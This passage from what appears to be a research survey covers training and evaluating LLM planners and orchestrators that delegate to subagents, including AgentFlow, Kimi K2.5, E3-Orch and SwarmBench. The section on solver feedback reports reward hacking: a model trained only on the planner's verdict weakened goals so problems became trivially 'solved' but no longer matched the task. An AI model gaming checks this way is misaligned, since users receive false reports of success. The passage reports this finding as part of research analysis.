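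Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, apply reinforcement learning to the model's own translations. A single 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has three roles. As a writer it produces the PDDL files, as a judge it predicts whether the planning program will solve them, and as an editor it repairs failures using the error messages. The rewards are

writer: b₀ + 0.3 · s

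editor: b − 0.1 · T

Here b₀ is 1 if the program solves the first draft and 0 otherwise, s is the judge's score between 0 and 1, b is the verdict on the final draft, and T is the number of repairs. If the second repair succeeds, the editor gets 0.8.

With at most six calls to the planning program per problem, the untrained Qwen model scored 49.8% on PlanBench by revising its files, and the trained system scored 70.8%. Both had the same base model and call limit, so this is good evidence that the training helped. But the training taught the model to state problems and repair them, while the program still chose the steps, so the result doesn't show anything about how the model chooses its own subgoals.

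### What the program cannot supply

A planning program solves the problem in the file, even if the user described a different one. In the five-block example, a model could reduce the goal to "block 2 is on the table". This is already true, so the program would report success with an empty plan.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the program's result alone, the program solved 39.8% of the problems as the model had written them. But 35.7% of those solvable files no longer matched the original task, most often because the model had weakened the goal, so only 25.6% of the problems were both solved and faithful to the description. The full method raised this to 66.3%.

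It isn't clear why the full method avoids the problem so well, since the judge learns only to predict the program's verdict, the same signal that caused the problem in the simpler method. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the version without a judge. One lists 13% faithful success on a disguised version of Blocksworld, and the other lists 0% success of any kind. The evidence that training on the verdict alone is dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that the full method fixes the problem.

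The model also has to supply the relevant facts. Error messages can help it notice a missing road if the omission makes the problem unsolvable, but an invented road may make the problem easier and produce no error. The problem description can also be ambiguous. In a trip-planning test, La Malfa and colleagues found that the reference answers count a travel day towards the stay in both cities, while GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure. Both readings can be written as valid PDDL, and the planning program can't determine which one is correct.

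Most tasks outside puzzles and logistics also lack a complete set of formal rules. Someone researching a question on the web can't list in advance what each search will return, so a planning program would have no domain file from which to derive subgoals. The model has to decide what to look for next.

### Training a model to use search and code

Li and colleagues used a system called AgentFlow to test whether training improves these decisions. At each turn, the planner writes a subgoal, picks a tool and selects the relevant notes from earlier turns. The tools can search the web, search Wikipedia, read a web page, run Python code or query a language model. An executor calls the tool, a third module checks whether there is enough information to stop, and a fourth writes the answer. All four modules are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, but Li and colleagues trained only the planner, using reinforcement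 learning (a version of GRPO with an outcome reward).

The results distinguish the effect of the tools from the effect of training. The first column shows the same Qwen model's scores without tools. Bamboogle and 2Wiki contain questions that require several facts, GAIA tests general assistants, and the other three tests are mathematical. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No tools | Tools, untrained planner | Tools, trained planner |
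|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 58.4 | 69.6 |
| 2Wiki | 23.0 | 60.0 | 77.2 |
| GAIA | 3.2 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 47.4 | 61.5 |
| Game of 24 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 53.0 |
| Average | 20.9 | 38.5 | 55.7 |

On average, the tools and the four-part design added 17.6 points, and training the planner added another 17.2. The tools accounted for most of the gain on the two search tests. On AMC 2023 and the Game of 24, they made no useful difference until the planner was trained.

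This is some of the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a planner, because the executor and the tools stayed the same. The planner's choice of next step changed in different ways on different tests. On medical exam questions, the share of calls that went to Google Search fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while the share that went to Wikipedia rose from zero to 59.8% and the share that read particular web pages rose from zero to 19.5%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 80%. On 2Wiki, which needs broad factual knowledge, the planner used Google Search more after training.

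Better subgoals may not explain all of the improvement. The planner could choose a better tool for the same subgoal, or phrase its request so that the executor makes fewer mistakes. In mathematics, it could also solve part of the problem itself and pass on the result. Li and colleagues don't test the three parts of the planner's output separately.

Using GPT-4o, a much larger model, as the planner with the same executor raised the average by only 5.8 points, about a third of the gain from training the small planner. This fits the earlier finding that a planner should suit its executor. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's decisions lowered the average by 19.0 points, which put the system slightly below Qwen without any tools. That is a surprisingly bad result for imitating a better planner, and it may be partly due to this particular setup, since supervised fine-tuning helped the web agents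 a great deal.

### Rewarding the search itself

AgentFlow's outcome reward doesn't show which searches helped. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) points out that few studies have checked whether such a reward improves search behaviour, and questions the usual assumption that it does.

Several methods therefore judge the search more directly. *SmartSearch* (2026) rewrites each poor query in an attempt, has the agent continue from there, and then trains the agent to prefer better attempts over worse ones. *QREF* (2026) trains a separate model to rewrite an agent's queries. It runs both the original and rewritten queries and rewards the model for finding more of the evidence the question requires. The paper uses reinforcement learning because supervised fine-tuning mainly taught the model the surface patterns of rewriting.

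The reward in *s3* (2025) comes closest to measuring usefulness. A searcher collects documents for a separate model that writes the answer, and its reward is

R = accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with documents from a plain search

The plain search uses the original question as its query. Training includes only questions that the answering model gets wrong with the documents this search returns, so the searcher earns a reward only when its own choices turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Like U(g), this reward compares success with and without the planner's contribution and depends on the model that uses that contribution. But it applies to the whole set of searches, so it doesn't show which query helped.

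## Dividing work among subagents: training the model that delegates

A language model can call another model much as it calls a search engine. The model that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results is called the orchestrator, and the model instances that do the parts are its subagents. Subgoals are unusually easy to study in this setup because the orchestrator has to write each one out as an instruction.

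### Subgoals written as instructions

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes two tools for this. One creates a subagent with a name and a role, and the other sends it a task in ordinary language. The subagent works on its own and returns a single message.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of gameplay footage split across 32 files. The orchestrator created 32 subagents and told each one which file to analyse and what to name its saved findings. It later created nine more to extract short clips. In a similar system, *AOrchestra* (2026), each subagent also receives the user's original question for reference, but its prompt tells it to concentrate on the task from the main agent.

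But an instruction can contain more than a subgoal. One of the clip instructions included the exact command to run, so the orchestrator had already worked out most of what the executor needed to do. The decision to delegate was also only partly the model's own. In its reasoning, the model cites a file of standing instructions that called for parallel subagents whenever videos were larger than 25 MB.

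### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

This training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents stay frozen, although Moonshot starts with small ones and moves to larger ones later. The algorithm treats their answers as observations, like a page that a browser returns. This avoids a credit assignment problem, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their parts well.

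The reward for an attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating subagents. It prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself and so never learns whether delegating would have worked better. But rewarding the creation of subagents also encourages spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator creates many of them without dividing the task sensibly. The second term counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term rewards success on the whole task.

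r_finish rewards only one part of usefulness, the chance of reaching a subgoal, so a pointless subtask that any subagent can finish scores as well as a necessary one. That is a good reason to phase out the two extra terms. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that only task performance counts by the end.

Moonshot also limits each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run at the same time:

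critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

The sum runs over the stages of an attempt. Suppose an agent has to look up twelve companies, taking five steps for each, and then write the answer in one step. Delegating the work takes one extra step.

| Division of the work (invented example) | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent looks up all twelve | 61 | 61 |
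| Four subagents look up nine, one, one and one | 62 | 47 |
| Twelve subagents look up one each | 62 | 7 |
| The same twelve, plus a duplicate of each | 122 | 7 |

An even division scores far higher than a lopsided one under this measure. But the duplicates in the last row don't change the score, so the measure neither rewards nor penalizes the orchestrator for adding redundant subagents.

The training tasks also encourage delegation. Moonshot wrote tasks that a single agent can hardly finish within the step limits, such as searching many independent sources, but did not tell the model to divide the work.

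The table compares how Kimi K2.5 performs alone and as an orchestrator. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch tasks require large tables of facts.

| Test | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Delegation helped, and on WideSearch it also cut the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5. But much of the gain on BrowseComp may have little to do with good subgoals. A single agent that discarded its history whenever its context filled up scored 74.9 there. Subagents also avoid filling their context, because each keeps its own short record.

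More importantly, neither column shows the effect of training, because *Kimi K2.5* doesn't include an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents for comparison. Accuracy did rise steadily during training, along with the number of subagents working in parallel. With frozen subagents, such a rise should come from the orchestrator, but if the curve spans the switch from small subagents to larger ones, some of it came from better subagents. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no other industrial system with a public description of training its orchestrator with reinforcement learning, and notes that outsiders can't reproduce the full details of this one.

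### Comparing decompositions from the same point

In *E3-ORCH* (September 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as an orchestrator that directs frozen executors. The orchestrator first writes a milestone, then splits it into subtasks, states which subtasks depend on which, and assigns each one to an executor. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. The orchestrator writes the next milestone only after seeing the results.

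One question was about a portrait in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and asked which of the bishops who consecrated its subject never became pope. The trained orchestrator's milestones were to identify the subject, find the consecrators, and work out which of them never became pope. The second would have been hard to plan in detail at the start because it depends on who the subject is.

For each training task, the orchestrator makes two complete attempts. The algorithm then goes back to randomly chosen decisions in those attempts, has the orchestrator decide again, and reruns everything after that point. It can replace both a milestone and its plan, or only the plan. Two rounds of this produce 16 new attempts. The alternatives share the same history and executors, so comparing their results shows the effect of the decision more clearly than comparing two unrelated attempts would.

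Each decision gets three rewards. If k of the n attempts that follow from a decision succeed, its performance reward is

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts. One success in one attempt gives 0.83, two in four give 0.92, and four in four give 0.996. The reward therefore takes account of how much evidence there is. But it compares each decision with one that has never worked, so once there are several attempts, it separates a mediocre decision from an excellent one only weakly.

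The cost reward is higher for decisions that lead to less executor output than their alternatives. A decision earns the completeness reward if it has the right format and, for a plan, if the executors can run it, whether or not it covers everything the task needs. The performance reward has ten times the weight of either of the other two.

### Results with frozen executors

Liu and colleagues compared their method with eleven others, including AgentFlow, the system in which Li and colleagues trained only the planner. They retrained AgentFlow with the same orchestrator model and training settings as their own method. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. For the last two columns, GPT-5-mini replaced the Qwen executors after training.

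| Test | One Qwen agent | AgentFlow | E3-Orch | AgentFlow, GPT-5-mini executes | E3-Orch, GPT-5-mini executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 35.0 | 69.4 | 73.2 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| ALFWorld | 31.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| WebShop | 19.5 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 86.5 | 89.4 |
| GAIA | 3.1 | 16.2 | 20.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 |

Across all seven tests and both kinds of executor, E3-Orch beat the best other method by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It also solved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much per unit of executor output as the best alternative.

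E3-Orch's lead over AgentFlow is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues reported higher scores than E3-Orch's for their own version of AgentFlow, 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 33.1% on GAIA, also using 7-billion-parameter Qwen models throughout. The two studies used different tools and training data, so this doesn't show that AgentFlow is better, but the retrained version may be a weak baseline.

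In the last column, the orchestrator still scored highest when a much stronger model carried out its instructions, although it had trained only with Qwen executors. So it had learned more about choosing subgoals than how to work around one executor's quirks. How much it added depended on the executor, at least on household tasks. GPT-5-mini already solved 87.1% of the ALFWorld tasks as a single agent, so the orchestrator added only eight points, compared with 39 for Qwen.

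One experiment provides rare evidence about scale because it compared orchestrators of two sizes that had the same kind of training and the same executors. The 7-billion-parameter orchestrator did better than the 3-billion-parameter one on every benchmark, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. On GAIA, for example, success rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. Since the training and executors were alike, the gain came from what the larger orchestrator wrote.

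Removing parts of the method lowered the average success rate as follows.

| Version | Mathematics | ALFWorld and WebShop | GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| Independent attempts in place of the tree | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| Plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 |
| No milestones, one plan for the whole task | 46.3 | 60.7 | 10.3 |

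Comparing alternatives from a shared point added about four points. Removing the milestones hurt performance most overall, which suggests an orchestrator does better when it sets one subgoal at a time and checks the result before setting the next. Without the cost reward, executor output rose by between 24% and 82%, but success fell only slightly. Without the completeness reward, the share of plans that the executors could run dropped from 95.4% to 60.4%.

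### What freezing the executors rules out

Because the executors were frozen, any improvement during training can't have come from subagents getting better at following the same instructions, as it could have in HiPER. But as with AgentFlow's planner, the orchestrator could have improved at something other than choosing subgoals, such as assigning executors, ordering subtasks or combining results. Its choice of executor changed during training, with the share of calls to the cheaper one falling from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld and rising from 62% to 77% on GAIA. Liu and colleagues interpret this as matching the executor to the difficulty of the task. But in their listed configuration both executors are the same Qwen model, and the "stronger" one differs only in that it can read twice as much text, at twice the price. The orchestrator may just have learned which tasks produce long records.

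The study also lacks the most useful comparison, an untrained orchestrator in the same workflow, which Li and colleagues included for AgentFlow. E3-Orch therefore gives better evidence about how to train an orchestrator than about how much training improves one.

### SwarmBench: orchestrators that can't do the work themselves

A benchmark can apply the same principle to existing models by giving them all the same subagents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 400 samples, 50 for each of eight tasks. Every orchestrator has the same six small models to draw on, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reads a short description of each. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer the task on its own, and part of the task is hidden from it.

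In the treasure hunt, for example, the orchestrator stays at a base and can't see the map. It has to send out scouts to find keys and open chests, and carriers to bring the chests back. Only chests that reach the base count, so an orchestrator that sends only scouts scores nothing, even if they open every chest.

The table gives the average score over all eight tasks and the scores on three of them. Root-cause analysis means finding out why a software system failed.

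| Orchestrator | Average | Mathematics | WideSearch | Root-cause analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 83.0 | 38.7 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 31.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 64.0 | 35.2 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 69.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 |

The six small models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 alone, so a good orchestrator can roughly double their scores, while Qwen3-30B hardly improved on the best of them. Extra spending doesn't fully explain the benefit. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator, the swarm scored 40.5 on writing long surveys, compared with 31.3 for Haiku alone on the same budget, though the swarm also had access to five other models.

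The two Qwen models differ in generation as well as size, so the gap between their averages doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Mathematics is an exception, because the smaller model scored five points higher there. That is a difference of only two or three problems out of 50, but it may not be due to chance alone. Mathematics is one of the tasks in which the orchestrator sees the most of the problem, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it on in an instruction. The scores suggest that this happens, since the best of the small models solved 31.6% of the problems alone, while orchestrators that were meant only to delegate to them reached 44% to 83%. If so, the mathematics score partly measures how good the orchestrator is at mathematics.

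### Splitting a task and putting it back together

A language model also graded each orchestrator on how well it split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining consistently scored lowest, especially among the weaker orchestrators. The model's grades correlated fairly well with a person's (0.68 to 0.79), although a plan can look sensible to a grader and still not work.

An orchestrator can choose good subgoals, have its subagents reach them, and still lose the benefit when it merges their answers. Better merging, rather than better subgoals, could also explain a rise in success after training, even when the subagents are frozen.

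Gao and colleagues also improved the orchestrators without training them, by having a language model turn past attempts into written advice about general workflows, small tricks and what each subagent model was good at. With this advice, GPT-5.4 rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on root-cause analysis and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long surveys. Removing the advice about subagents hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds, which fits the idea that a subgoal's usefulness depends on which subagent carries it out. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the past attempts came from SwarmBench itself. The advice also didn't always help on other tasks. Advice drawn from tasks that involved reading many documents lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's WideSearch score from 19.1 to 11.4.

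### Why the most subagents didn't bring the best score

Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other orchestrator in SwarmBench, yet its average score was the second lowest of the ten. Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number of subagents, probably because they spent less time waiting or repeating each other's work.

Moonshot's training plausibly explains this. Early in training, Moonshot rewarded Kimi K2.5 for creating subagents. It also used tasks that favour delegation and limited critical steps, a measure that doesn't count redundant work. The reward for creating subagents had faded by the end, but if extra subagents did no harm, nothing in the training would have stopped the model from creating them.

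The executors also changed. Kimi K2.5 had learned to direct Moonshot's own models, and could search, browse and run code itself when a subtask went badly. In SwarmBench it had to direct small models from other developers and couldn't use those tools itself. The effect of the setup is clearest on WideSearch, where the same model scored 79.0 in Moonshot's tests and 12.1 in SwarmBench. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 38.7 in SwarmBench. The orchestrator's skill alone can't explain Kimi K2.5's drop, so its low average is only weak evidence that the training failed.

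Kimi K2.5 came second on root-cause analysis and on the treasure hunt, two tasks where assigning roles matters most. This may reflect its training, but SwarmBench doesn't include a version of the model from before that training, so we can't tell.

Running subagents in parallel may not be the main benefit of delegation. Gao and colleagues tested AOrchestra, which runs its subagents one after another, with GPT-5.4 as the delegating model. It scored 38.6 on WideSearch and 10.7 on root-cause analysis, practically the same as the parallel system. But the parallel system was clearly better at reading many documents (48.8 against 36.0) and at writing long surveys.

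### Newer models

According to the survey of orchestration, Moonshot has since raised the maximum from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps in Kimi K2.5 to 300 and 4,000 in K2.6. These limits don't show whether the additional subtasks are worth running. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports two further generations, K3 in July and the 3-trillion-parameter K3.1 Pro in October. SwarmBench covers none of these.

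A benchmark from October produced a different ranking. *MS-Eval* (2026) tested eight frontier models on office-style tasks with many tools, and compared each model's delegation with annotations of when and to whom it should have delegated. Open models did best. Delegating generally cost more. It made most of the open models more successful and more efficient than they were alone, but made the closed models worse by both measures.

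This doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-5.4's first place in SwarmBench. *MS-Eval* measures what delegation adds to a model that could also do the work itself, and a strong model has less to gain from delegating. In SwarmBench, the model can't do the work itself. A model can therefore be the best at writing subgoals for other models and still do better without delegating, in which case its subgoals have negative usefulness however sensible they are.

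Some of the loss may come from subagents that keep following a bad instruction. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can ask the orchestrator to change its task or resources, or recommend abandoning the current path. The subagent is often the first to discover that a subgoal is out of reach, and reporting this gives the orchestrator a chance to replace the subgoal before the budget runs out.
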